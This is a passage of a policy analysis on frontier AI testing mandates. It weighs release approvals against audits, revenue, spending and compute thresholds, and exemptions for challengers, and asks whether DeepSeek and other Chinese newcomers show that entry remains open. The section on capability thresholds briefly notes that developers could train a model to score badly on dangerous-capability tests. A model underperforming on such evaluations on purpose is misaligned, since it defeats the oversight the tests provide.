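A company can avoid most fines by following the rules, but whether a release is blocked may depend on an official's judgement, and investors have to allow for that. If they see a 5% chance that the government will permanently block a model that cost $1 billion to build, the expected loss is $50 million, four times the yearly cost of the thorough testing programme. An incumbent may face the same risk, but it has other models to sell.

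Government blocks disrupted releases by two AI companies in June 2026. Anthropic took Fable 5 and a more powerful model, Mythos 5, offline within days of unveiling them, to comply with a government directive that barred foreign nationals from using them. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to about 20 customers whom the administration had approved, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026). OpenAI had already spent several weeks attacking and strengthening its own safeguards, and it said such government access should not become the long-term default. The Commerce Department allowed the full launch after CAISI ran more tests, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 launches Thursday after a delay forced by the U.S. government*.

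No testing mandate was in force in either case, though critics could cite both as a preview of Sacks's DMV. Under the executive order, the testing provisions do not authorise mandatory licensing or clearance before release. Representative Lori Trahan, who co-wrote the FRONTIER Act, complained that officials were deciding company by company, with "No law. No process." Without a mandate, companies may therefore face delays at an official's discretion, which are harder to plan for than a statutory test with a deadline. Both blocks also applied to leading companies, which gave any rival with a comparable model two weeks to win their customers.

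### Testing in parallel, with a deadline

Defenders answer that most of the waiting is avoidable. Developers save intermediate versions of a model, called checkpoints, throughout training, and testers can start on these while training continues. SecureBio tested GPT-6.2 Astra this way in the last weeks before launch. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes making this approach a legal requirement. A developer would file a digital fingerprint of each checkpoint with an auditor and then wait a fixed number of days, starting at 10 and perhaps rising to 90, before using that checkpoint for anything except safety testing. Training would continue during the wait.

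The proposal is stricter than a test before public release because it also stops the developer from using the new model for its own research. However, its timetable is predictable, and a challenger that files early could lose little time on the release itself. Parallel testing works less well when a model changes late in development, because testers have to repeat some of their work on the final version. Lawmakers also have to specify how large a change restarts the timetable.

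A time limit on review protects the challenger from the longest delays. Cutting the maximum from 90 days to 30 reduces the example challenger's spending during the wait from $247 million to $82 million. The White House made that cut after concerns about American competitiveness, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. Arvind Krishna, IBM's chief executive, has said that reviews should take "a few days or a few weeks". The limit works only if the developer can release the model when time runs out. If silence counts as refusal, an understaffed agency can keep the challenger from selling by missing its deadline. But if developers can release without approval, a dangerous model could reach the public because nobody had time to finish testing it.

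### Approving each release or auditing the company

The defenders' best answer to Sacks is that a mandate does not have to delay releases. Under scheduled audits, such as the FRONTIER Act's yearly compliance audit, an outside auditor examines the company at fixed intervals, and the developer can release a model on the day it is ready. Release-by-release approval, which the Hawley-Blumenthal bill comes close to, requires a developer to submit each covered model and wait for permission to sell it.

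Kahn answered Sacks by pointing to San Francisco, where more than 3,000 restaurants compete under food safety rules. The comparison fits scheduled audits much better than approvals, because inspectors visit kitchens from time to time but restaurants don't need approval for each new dish before it goes on the menu.

The difference in delay grows with the number of releases. A developer with six covered releases a year, each needing a three-week approval, would have a model waiting for 18 weeks of the year if the reviews did not overlap. With a yearly audit, no model would wait, though the audit would still cost the $300,000 to $1 million or more estimated earlier. An audit that finds a fault can still lead to penalties, but the company can usually correct the fault while it keeps selling. Sacks's objection about a queue therefore applies to approvals and has little force against scheduled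 audits.

Scheduled audits give up some safety in return. An auditor who visits in January may never examine a model that the company releases in March. If that model turns out to be dangerous, auditors can establish only after the release that the company broke its own rules. Testing after release has the same drawback. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* records that METR evaluated DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models without the company's involvement. Such evaluations don't delay launches, but once a developer has published a model's weights, the trained parameters that anyone can then download and run, it can't recall them. People who want a test to stop the most dangerous releases will therefore accept some delay, at least for models that go well beyond what is already available.

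### Who should wait?

Amodei thinks the leaders should do most of the waiting. Sacks made his "DMV" remark in response to a post in which Amodei wrote that Anthropic tries very hard to make proposals that slow down frontier companies and give smaller competitors an advantage. Amodei cited exemptions for small firms and a testing process that Anthropic had urged CAISI and the White House to adopt, with more rigorous tests for frontier models than for those behind the frontier. If the leader's model waits four weeks and a follower's waits one, the follower gains three weeks, so such a rule would work against incumbents.

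His account of Anthropic's motives does little to answer the question, but anyone can check whether a particular bill has the features he describes. Lighter tests help a challenger that is still catching up. They stop helping once it has caught up, because its next model then faces the same rigorous test as the leader's. A four-week wait that delays some of the leader's sales could then cost the challenger more than a third of its remaining cash.

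## Do the duties reach only firms that are already large?

A common reply to the charge of entrenchment is that small developers can be exempted altogether, not just given lighter tests. In *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*, Amodei (2025) defended SB 53, California's law on frontier models, on these grounds. He wrote that the law exempts any company with gross revenue below $500 million a year and so applies only to the very largest AI companies. Anthropic had supported the exemption to protect start-ups and had proposed an early version of it. He also wrote that harming start-ups would make no sense because they are among Anthropic's most important customers.

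The point about customers is the weaker one. Anthropic has a commercial reason to protect start-ups that pay to build on Claude, such as one making a legal assistant, but none to protect start-ups that train rival models. Anyone can check the wording of the law to see whether the exemption protects those rivals.

### What the laws and bills require

California, New York and Illinois define a frontier model almost as the FRONTIER Act does, with a threshold of 10^26 training operations. The count includes any later fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose). A company that trains such a model is a frontier developer and has a few duties whatever its size. Heavier duties apply above a financial threshold. The EU and Anthropic set their compute thresholds at 10^25 operations, a tenth as many.

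| Measure and status | Who has duties | Main duties | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047: governor vetoed it, September 2024 | Developers of models above 10^26 FLOP that cost over $100 million to train | Safety protocol, shutdown ability, risk assessments, outside audits | None |
| California SB 53: law | All frontier developers | Basic report on each new model; incident reports within 15 days | January 2026 |
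| | Those with revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year | Also a public safety framework and summaries of risk assessments | January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act: law, with amendments of March 2026 | Same two groups as California | As California, but incident reports within 72 hours; large firms also register and share the regulator's costs | January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315: law | Same two groups as California | As New York, plus a yearly outside audit of large firms | January 2027; framework and audit January 2028 |
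| EU AI Act: law | Developers of models above 10^25 FLOP, which the EU presumes to carry systemic risk; no revenue line | Model evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports, security | August 2025 |
| Anthropic's framework: proposal of June 2026 | Developers of models above 10^25 FLOP with over $500 million a year in AI revenue or over $1 billion a year in AI research spending | Tests for four kinds of risk, outside evaluation, risk report every six months | Outside evaluation within six months of enactment |
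| FRONTIER Act: House bill in committee | All frontier developers | Report on each new model; incident reports within 72 hours | Incident reporting system within 180 days of enactment |
| | Large: revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending over 36 months | Also a public framework, yearly compliance audit and registration | One year after enactment, or 90 days after qualifying if later |
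| | Very large: revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over 36 months | Also ongoing assessment by an IVO, with a report at least every six months | One year after an IVO is first available, or 90 days after qualifying if later |

Lawmakers in California and New York have moved towards wider exemptions. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) shows that in July 2025 the bill covered every developer of a model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The committee proposed adding a revenue threshold of $100 million, to avoid overburdening start-ups, and requiring yearly audits from 2030. The final text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), sets the threshold at $500 million and does not require audits.

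New York's original law used a $100 million training-cost test, according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025). The legislature replaced that test with California's revenue threshold. It also cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

Illinois added an audit requirement in a law that Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) calls it the first state law to require independent audits of frontier developers. Because most of these developers offer their models nationwide, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026) describes the three state laws together as a de facto national standard.

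The FRONTIER Act remains a proposal. The U.S. House of Representatives referred it to two committees on 23 July 2026, and it was still there in September. If Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends in January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

Its revenue threshold for large developers is $50 million over 36 months, or about $17 million a year, which is one-thirtieth of the states' $500 million threshold. Small firms are spared mainly by the spending test, because a developer enters the large tier only if it meets both tests.

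The state laws and the FRONTIER Act count all of a company's revenue, plus that of its affiliates, whereas Anthropic (2026) would count only revenue from AI. A carmaker new to AI with $50 billion in sales would therefore become a large developer under the state laws as soon as it trained a frontier model. It would enter the FRONTIER Act's large tier only after spending $1 billion on AI.

Amodei's description of SB 53 was slightly too generous, because a frontier developer with no revenue still has to publish a report with each new model and tell the state about serious safety incidents. The report is short and gives contact details, the release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and any restrictions. Only large developers have to add summaries of their risk assessments.

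The penalties differ more. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* lets the attorney general seek civil penalties only from large developers, and Levi and colleagues describe the Illinois penalties the same way. The FRONTIER Act allows fines of up to $1 million a day against a frontier developer of any size, and it lets the Secretary of Commerce suspend the developer's model in an emergency.

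### Four imaginary firms

The next table applies these rules to four invented companies. Their revenue and spending figures cover the past 36 months, and all except the start-up have trained a model using more than 10^26 operations.

| Company | State laws | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up that adapts another firm's model | No duties | No duties | No duties |
| Research lab: no revenue, $2 billion spent | Basic report and incident reports | Report on each model and incident reports | All duties if it spends over $1 billion in a year |
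| New seller: $60 million revenue, $1.2 billion spent | Basic report and incident reports | Large tier: framework and yearly audit | All duties if it spends over $1 billion in a year |
| Established firm: $8 billion revenue, $12 billion spent | Framework; yearly audit in Illinois from 2028 | Very large tier: framework, yearly audit and IVO | All duties |

**The start-up** has no duties because it doesn't use 10^26 operations itself. Guido Appenzeller, an investing partner at a16z, worries in the firm's *What Counts as an AI Startup?* that a law might also count the operations used to train the original model, which would put many adapted models over the threshold. The states' definition of a frontier *model* does include the original training run, but California and New York define a frontier *developer* as a company that has itself used, or intends to use, that much computation. Davis Wright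 Tremaine also interprets the New York law as excluding companies that only build applications on other firms' models, in *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

Most adaptation uses far less computation than the threshold. Appenzeller and Perault describe a small model that DeepSeek made by training Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama model on about a million worked answers. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token. If each answer ran to 5,000 tokens, the job needed about 2 × 10^21 operations, or one fifty-thousandth of the threshold. SB 1047 would have set a lower threshold for fine-tuning. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, its definition included a covered model that someone had fine-tuned with 3 × 10^25 operations or more, which is still about 14,000 times the DeepSeek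 job.

A research lab with no revenue stays in the lowest tier of the FRONTIER Act however much it spends. Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, calls this a loophole. He points out that a company could spend well over $10 billion before making a sale and still avoid the IVO assessment. He wants Congress to put a developer in the top tier if it passes either the revenue or the spending threshold.

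**The new seller's** duties depend on which threshold applies. It has earned only $60 million in three years, so it can't have passed the states' annual threshold of $500 million, and the states require neither a framework nor an audit from it. The FRONTIER Act would require both, so the company's duties would increase if the Act became law and displaced the state rules.

The reverse can also happen. A frontier developer with revenue of $600 million last year and AI spending of $900 million over 36 months would be large under the state laws but would owe only the lowest-tier duties under the FRONTIER Act.

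**The established firm** is large under every measure. Its revenue averages $2.7 billion a year, more than five times the states' line.

The EU's systemic-risk duties apply regardless of a company's revenue or size, so the research lab, the new seller and the established firm would all have to meet them if they offered their models in Europe. The claim that the duties reach only large firms is accurate for the heaviest American duties. It is less accurate for the FRONTIER Act's yearly audit, which can reach a company with average sales of $20 million a year, and it is false for the EU's duties.

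### How long the exemptions last

A threshold that covers a handful of companies today may cover many more in a few years. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts that 103 to 306 models will have passed 10^25 operations by the end of 2028, and that 45 to 148 will have passed 10^26 (90% intervals). It estimates how much computing power will be available for AI, then divides it among training runs of different sizes, following the pattern of 2017 to 2023. In this forecast, the number of models above any fixed threshold grows faster each year. The paper treats its central estimates as closer to a minimum because the database behind them is selective.

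The forecast counts models, and most frontier developers release several. If ten companies each had ten models above 10^26 operations, the total would be 100, but only ten companies would have duties. So the forecast doesn't show that hundreds of start-ups will need auditors, though it does suggest that a computation threshold will become less selective unless officials raise it.

Appenzeller calls any threshold set at a fixed number of operations a "time bomb" because chips keep getting faster. An Nvidia H100, a chip many AI developers use, performs about 4 × 10^15 operations a second, roughly a thousand times more than the chips of ten years earlier. Running at full speed, one H100 would need about 800 years to complete 10^26 operations. If the trend continued for another decade, one chip would need about 290 days, and a hobbyist could count as a frontier developer.

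This objection is strong against a law that has only a computation threshold. It is weaker against the state laws, which would require the hobbyist to write a short report and disclose serious incidents. Officials can also adjust some of the thresholds. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions every year from 2027, although the legislature would have to adopt them. Under the FRONTIER Act, officials could raise the computation, revenue and spending lines themselves and would have to review them at least every two years.

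### Revenue or training cost?

Lawmakers can base a monetary threshold on a company's revenue or its spending. Appenzeller and Perault prefer revenue. They argue that an expensive building usually has a large property developer behind it, whereas investors give young AI companies large sums specifically to train expensive models. They estimate that as much as 90% of the cost of developing a model comes before the final training run, in data, experiments and failed attempts. A $100 million threshold that included all these costs would cover many start-ups.

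They also think that nobody can reliably say what a model cost. Suppose one company spends $40 million on a model's initial training and another spends $10 million improving it. The second company could count its training cost as $10 million or $50 million, and it may not know the larger figure. By contrast, revenue appears in a company's accounts, and a company with plenty of it can hire lawyers and auditors.

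They are right that revenue is easier to measure and better reflects what a company can pay, but it is a poor guide to danger because a lab can train a powerful model before it has any customers.

The level of the threshold also matters. Appenzeller and Perault suggest borrowing one from an earlier bill, such as the $550 billion cutoff in a federal proposal about online platforms or the $100 billion revenue threshold in a Texas proposal. They reject the $5 million threshold in a Colorado proposal as far too low. In August 2026, a $100 billion revenue threshold would have exempted Anthropic, whose revenue was then running at $65 billion a year. A mandate that exempted one of the leading frontier developers would do little for safety.

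A successful company may not stay below a $500 million revenue threshold for long. In his 2025 statement, Amodei wrote that Anthropic's annual rate of revenue had grown from $1 billion to $7 billion in nine months. At that pace, a company would go from $50 million a year to $500 million in less than eleven months.

Few companies grow that fast, but a16z mentions one with a small staff that reached annualized revenue of $500 million about 15 months after it started. a16z objects that California's law would put such a company in the same category as Google and Microsoft. The law would do so only if the company had also trained a model using more than 10^26 operations, and a16z doesn't say that it had.

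The law also uses revenue from the previous calendar year instead of the current annual rate. If the company's sales had risen steadily from nothing over those 15 months, it would have taken in about $310 million altogether. The heavier duties could not begin before the following January. Fast growth shortens the exemption, but the company should have several months' notice before it ends.

### What happens when a company crosses the line

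A single sale could push the new seller's revenue over 36 months past $50 million. The FRONTIER Act would then require the seller to publish a safety framework, register with the government, pay a fee and hire an auditor. Once the Act is fully in effect, the seller would have 90 days to do so. It would also have to send officials a summary of the risks from its internal use of frontier models, normally every three months.

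The lowest level of outside audit described earlier costs $300,000 to $600,000. That is at most 0.15% of the $400 million that the new seller spends on AI in an average year, but up to 3% of its average yearly revenue of $20 million. A company that has invested $1.2 billion would be unlikely to turn away customers to avoid the audit.

The jump would be larger if the company had to build a testing programme from nothing. The thorough programme priced earlier costs $12.2 million a year, which is 3% of the new seller's yearly AI spending and 61% of its revenue. The Act might not require that much, because the compliance audit checks the company against its own framework. The minimum content of a framework will depend on regulations that officials have not yet written.

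Provos worries about how early the duties in Anthropic's framework would reach a well-funded challenger, and the framework's text supports that worry. A lab that trains large models and spends $1.1 billion a year on AI research would be subject to every duty before its first sale, because the framework does not also require revenue.

His objection applies less well to the other American measures. The FRONTIER Act would require the same lab to have a framework and an audit once it had earned $50 million, still early in its life as a business. The state laws would not impose those duties until it had earned more than $500 million in a calendar year. The IVO assessment would begin only when its revenue over 36 months passed $5 billion, by which point most people would call it an incumbent.

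The timing that Provos dislikes has a safety rationale. A challenger threatens incumbents when its models become as capable as theirs, which is also when its models may become as dangerous. A law that waits until the challenger is rich protects competition better but leaves those models with little outside scrutiny in the meantime.

### Regulating companies instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, would base coverage on the company and drop the computation test. Their sample wording would cover a developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year or plans to do so in the current one. They offer the figure as an example and say lawmakers could choose another.

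They mainly argue that training computation has become a poor guide to what a model can do. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model from 2024, could outperform many frontier models in mathematics and coding, though it almost certainly fell below the 10^26 threshold. Models of this kind do better when they use more computation on each answer, which a training threshold doesn't count.

Computation is also hard to define. Lawmakers would have to decide whether to include failed training runs and the computation used to generate training data. Two states could decide differently and so cover different models. Developers would have an incentive to keep each model just under the threshold, and regulators might then investigate training methods to catch those that do.

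Some risks have little to do with the size of any one model. A company might guard a powerful algorithm so badly that a foreign government steals it, or fail to notice an employee sabotaging its safety systems. It might also run hundreds of small models together, each below the threshold. Rules for the company as a whole can address all of these risks.

Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that a high enough spending threshold would also protect competition by sparing start-ups and reducing the pressure towards a concentrated market. Lawmakers would also have to revise it less often, because the companies at the frontier change more slowly than their models.

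But their test would exempt some challengers and cover others. The new seller, at an average of $400 million a year, would probably be exempt, although the FRONTIER Act would require it to have an audit. A research lab that spent $1.1 billion in a year would have duties despite having no income, the result Appenzeller and Perault want to avoid. A company that built a dangerous model cheaply would have no duties.

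A spending threshold also raises the question of which spending to count. The FRONTIER Act includes money spent on security and evaluation, so a developer that tests more moves closer to the $1 billion threshold for the large tier. The effect is small, because a year of the thorough programme costs 1.2% of that amount.

The state laws and the FRONTIER Act already combine the two approaches. They use computation to identify frontier developers and money to sort them by size, and they place most of the heavier duties on the company. Ball and Ramakrishnan's criticism of computation still applies, because a company with no model above 10^26 operations has no duties under any of these measures, however much it earns or spends.

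### What the exemptions cost in safety

Under the state laws, the research lab could train a model as capable as any incumbent's and release the weights without getting an outside evaluation or publishing its own risk assessment. The state would learn of a serious incident only after it had happened.

In SB 53, California's legislature found that models from smaller companies, or from companies behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that further legislation may then be needed. The July 2025 version of the bill would have required the attorney general to send the legislature a proposal promptly after determining that less wealthy developers might create such a risk.

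The FRONTIER Act has a similar gap. Every frontier developer must include in its report any risk assessments it carried out under its safety framework, but only large developers have to write a framework. A smaller developer without one may have no assessments to include. The Secretary of Commerce could still suspend its model in an emergency, if officials knew enough about the model to see the danger.

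This emergency power doesn't extend to models below 10^26 operations. King criticises the Act because officials could raise that threshold but never lower it, even if developers learned to build equally capable models with less computation. Suppose a dangerous ability first appears in a model that took 2 × 10^26 operations to train, and the computation needed falls by two-thirds each year. After one year, a developer could reproduce the ability with about 7 × 10^25 operations and have no duties under the Act. After three years, it would need about 7 × 10^24, below even the EU's threshold.

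An exemption helps competition more when the company is small. The lean testing programme priced earlier costs $2.3 million a year, which is 23% of the budget of a company that spends $10 million a year, but 0.3% of the research lab's average yearly spending of about $670 million. An exemption therefore relieves the small company of a serious burden but saves the research lab very little, and the lab's models are much more likely to be dangerous.

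The argument for exempting a lab with billions to spend is therefore weak, at least where the law requires audits but not prior approval. King's either-or rule would fix the problem only for labs that have spent $10 billion. Applying the same rule to the large tier would bring in the research lab, but also every frontier developer with more than $50 million of revenue, however little it had spent. Congress could avoid that by defining the large tier by spending alone.

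### Thresholds based on capability

None of these monetary thresholds would catch a small company that builds a dangerous model cheaply. Anthropic suggests that lawmakers may eventually need a threshold based on what a model can do, because the computation needed to train a dangerous model may fall. King proposes a version in which the Department of Commerce would choose rigorous benchmarks that indicate the potential for catastrophic risk. A model that scored high enough on any one of them would count as a frontier model, even if it fell below the computation threshold.

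A developer can't know before training how well its model will score. Under a capability threshold, a start-up might therefore raise money for an ordinary project and discover at the end that it owed the duties of a frontier developer. One of SB 53's criteria for revising thresholds is how far a company can tell in advance whether the law will apply to it. Thresholds based on the previous year's revenue or planned computation meet this criterion well, because a company knows both figures before it starts training.

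Ball and Ramakrishnan raise a more serious objection. If finding a dangerous ability brings a company under the law, the company has a reason not to look for one. The public relies heavily on developers to discover such abilities, so the law could reduce what everyone knows about the risks. They add that experts still disagree about which properties are dangerous and how to measure them, and that many of these properties would appear during training, when they are hardest to assess.

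Outside testers could remove part of developers' incentive not to look for dangerous abilities. A government agency could run a short set of tests on every new model above a low computation threshold, and full duties would apply only to models that scored highly. Eight runs of the public agent comparison described earlier would cost about $36,000 per model. Tests for dangerous abilities would probably cost more, but taxpayers could afford to screen dozens of models a year at several times that price. Developers could still try to train a model to do badly on the tests, and a brief screening might miss an ability that appears only when the model has more time to work.

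A capability threshold would also end the exemption for an efficient challenger. A small company that matched the most advanced models at a tenth of the cost would face the same duties as the incumbents, with far less money to pay for them. Legislators who wanted to test its model and keep it in the market would have to lower its costs in some other way, for instance by paying for the tests with public money.

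## Does DeepSeek show that newcomers can still reach the frontier?

DeepSeek is the usual example of a small, efficient company catching up with the leaders. It grew out of High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund. It released V3 in December 2024 and its reasoning model, R1, a month later. *LLMs4All* (2025), a review of language models, rates R1's reasoning as level with that of OpenAI's o1, one of the strongest models at the time. Defenders of testing mandates can argue that if an outsider could catch up, incumbents have no secure lead for a mandate to protect.

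Most people who drew lessons from DeepSeek in early 2025 were arguing about antitrust. A City Journal article held that DeepSeek could not have succeeded if the big technology companies were as dominant as antitrust enforcers believed. Brookings' *DeepSeek is not a good reason* (2025) used the same example to call for more antitrust enforcement, arguing that start-ups drive innovation. The Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Breaking the Moat* comes closest to defending testing. It argues that cheaper training could open up the field if regulation supports both competition and safety.

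The trade group ACT | The App Association drew two different lessons from DeepSeek within two days. *From the FTC's Shade to Vance's Sunshine in Paris* (2025) praised the company for overcoming scarce inputs, limited capital and "run-of-the-mill regulatory hurdles". *DeepSeek's Message to Western Policymakers* (2025) then warned that early regulation could deter new entrants. Both claims can be true if the ordinary hurdles are low and a new AI law would be a high one.

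### What DeepSeek spent

DeepSeek's own *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) puts the cost of training V3 at $5.576 million. The company ran 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips for about two months, or 2.788 million chip-hours, and assumed a rental price of $2 an hour. The figure covers only chip time for that training, and leaves out salaries, earlier research and all the experiments on the model's design and data.

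The number of chip-hours is plausible. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) used standard formulas to estimate that a model of V3's size should need about 2.5 million. V3 was still unusually efficient. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) compares it with Meta's Llama 3.1, which took 30.84 million hours on better chips and performed no better.

DeepSeek reported in a September 2025 *Nature* paper that the extra training that turned V3 into R1 cost $294,000.

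So the $5.6 million is probably accurate for what it covers, but a newcomer could not produce V3 with that sum alone, because it would first have to pay a research team for the failed experiments. DeepSeek could afford those. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* quotes DeepSeek's chief executive as saying that "Money has never been the problem for us" and that the problem was the ban on advanced chips. DeepSeek would probably have paid a testing bill of a few million dollars without much trouble, though a long wait for approval might have been a bigger problem.

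### How far behind the newcomers are

In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company estimated that its newest large model, V4 Pro, trailed the best models by about three to six months. CAISI (2026), the US government's testing centre, put the gap at about eight months. The estimates differ mainly because they used different tests. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek reported, V4 Pro looked about as capable as American models released two months earlier. CAISI added tests that no developer could have seen. On one of these, in which a model rewrites software in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

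Moonshot, another Chinese company, seemed to close the gap in July 2026 with Kimi K3. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that K3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in a ranking of front-end coding (building what users see on a website). In a broader ranking, it finished ahead of Anthropic's previous flagship, at a 40% lower price.

K3 did less well on offensive cyber tasks. British and American government testers found it far behind the leading American models, though it beat every other open-weight model, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. CAISI cautions that its cyber estimate for K3 comes from a single benchmark with 41 tasks.

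By December the gap looked wider. The entrepreneur 祁 (2026), in *美国大模型为何再度领先？*, describes a general index on which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scores 65 and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scores 47 and ranks twelfth. Part of the change came from a revision of the index in late October, which added harder reasoning, real software engineering and more unpublished tests. The same Kimi model had ranked fourth before the revision. 祁 thinks the revised index is fairer and shows a gap that the old one hid. CAISI's results for V4 Pro are consistent with this view, since that model also did worse on tests its developer had not chosen.

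Newcomers have therefore come within months of the frontier without leading it, which can still be enough to compete. Provos notes that Z.ai, a Chinese developer, charges $4.40 per million output tokens for its GLM-5.2 model, while Anthropic charges $50 for Fable 5. Many customers don't need the best model, so a follower charging about a tenth of the price limits what an incumbent can charge them.

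Newcomers have not yet taken much revenue from the incumbents. Z.ai had revenue of $105 million in 2025, according to CAISI (2026). At its August 2026 sales rate, Anthropic earned that much in about 14 hours.

### New companies and old giants

The word "newcomer" covers very different companies, and only some of them are evidence about start-ups.

| Company | Began | Resources | Position in 2026 |
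|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 2023 | Hedge fund backing | V4 Pro about eight months behind in April |
| Moonshot | 2023 | Investors' money | Kimi K3.1 Pro the top Chinese model in December |
| Z.ai | 2019 | $105 million revenue in 2025; market value of $65 billion in July 2026 | GLM-5.2 probably the best open-weight model at its release |
| xAI | 2023 | Elon Musk's backing; now part of SpaceX, which owns the world's largest AI data centre | Develops the Grok models |
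| Amazon | 1994 | One of the world's largest companies | Released the open-weight model Ergo on 1 December |

On Amazon's own coding test, its Ergo model passed 65% of tasks at a tenth of the cost of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which passed 85%, according to The Rundown AI. This shows that a very rich, established company can still enter a new market, which few critics of mandates deny. Amazon already employs plenty of lawyers and security staff, so a testing mandate would hardly slow it down.

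xAI is a new company with an old fortune behind it. It is better evidence than Amazon that an American newcomer can build frontier models, but few founders could raise as much. Anthropic is a useful case too. It began only in 2021 and now has the top model on the index that 祁 describes, so today's incumbents include a recent challenger.

Z.ai is the closest match to the challenger in this report's worked examples, and both had revenue of about $100 million. The thorough testing programme priced earlier would cost $12.2 million a year, or 12% of Z.ai's 2025 revenue. But Z.ai could pay for testing with money raised from investors instead of sales revenue, since they valued the company at $7 billion when it listed in January 2026 and at $65 billion six months later.

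There are also many more challengers in China than in the United States. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three American frontier champions and a changing group of dozens of Chinese companies. CAISI (2025) also noted a growing number of Chinese developers near the front of the open-weight field. This matters if the critics are worried about competition inside the United States, because the American list is short and most of the examples in the entry reply come from abroad.

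### A success outside the mandate

No US testing mandate applied to DeepSeek when it released V3 and R1, so its success doesn't show whether testing costs would have deterred it or any other developer. It is evidence against the last of the four premises set out at the start, that incumbents keep more of the market, but only for a market without a mandate.

The rules now in force would not have covered DeepSeek's models either, even if a company in San Francisco had built them. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token. At six operations per active parameter per token, training it on 14.8 trillion tokens took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, one-thirtieth of the 10^26 threshold in the American state laws. V4 Pro has 49 billion active parameters and was trained on 33 trillion tokens, which took about 9.7 × 10^24 operations before its final stages of training.

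Defenders of testing mandates have a stronger case if they argue more narrowly that a newcomer can get within several months of the frontier while staying far below the computation threshold, so a mandate set at 10^26 operations would not apply to it. This argument fails for a company that wants to lead, because it will probably need a bigger training run. It also fails if lawmakers replace the computation threshold with one based on capability.

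The example also has a selection problem, since DeepSeek is well known because it succeeded. A company that decided not to train a large model because of the cost of testing would have no model to rank. Even if a dozen companies succeeded under a mandate, we would not know how many others had stayed out.

### China's own test before release

DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai did face one kind of testing mandate in China. The essay *SB 1047*, which defends the California bill of that name, responds to concerns about Chinese competition by noting that Chinese regulators already require developers of large language models to pass extensive testing before deployment.

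China's interim measures, which took effect in August 2023, require a company to complete a security assessment and register its algorithm before it offers the mainland public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. A technical standard from February 2024 lists 31 risks to assess in five groups: content that violates "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial misconduct, violations of other people's rights, and unreliability in sensitive uses such as medicine. The developer needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of the model's answers to a sample of 1,000 must be acceptable.

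The Cyberspace Administration of China had registered 346 services by the end of March 2025, so the testing requirement did not close the market. This is better evidence that newcomers can still enter than DeepSeek's success alone, because these challengers had to test before release.

The Chinese assessment still differs from the American proposals, since it mostly concerns what a chatbot says rather than whether it can help with an attack. The cost of the Chinese process doesn't seem to be public. Running a fixed list of short questions is cheap, but preparing the application and waiting for an answer may not be. A developer that can afford the Chinese test might still struggle to pay for long cyber tasks or trials with human participants.

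Chinese challengers could also look for customers at home without competing openly against OpenAI or Anthropic, because US companies restrict access to their models from China. That advantage, which American challengers would lack, may have made registration less of a burden.

### Copying from the incumbents

Another doubt is whether DeepSeek and the others reached the frontier independently. In September 2026, the American security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai, of industrial-scale distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Their *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) describes distillation as the core of these companies' development strategy and calls DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure misleading because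 it omits the true cost of data taken from American models.

Some details in the advisory don't fit DeepSeek's early success well. The agencies list twelve American models that they say DeepSeek distilled to train R1 and V3. One of them is GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, seven months after R1, so that entry can only refer to later versions of DeepSeek's models. GPT-4 and GPT-4o are also on the list, and they were available early enough to help train the original versions. The agencies also say that Moonshot extracted significant data from Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, but Anthropic unveiled Fable 5 only in June 2026, and Moonshot released K3 in mid-July.

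The agencies estimate that the six companies extracted billions of tokens. Ten billion would be less than 0.1% of the 14.8 trillion DeepSeek used to train V3, but a small amount of good data can matter a lot late in training. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation, describes a Chinese university project that turned about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 into 10,750 examples and used them to train a 72-billion-parameter model.

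A US official told Reuters that Washington sees distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, but two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. V3's efficiency partly supports the second view, because copying answers doesn't explain why the rest of the training took so few chip-hours.

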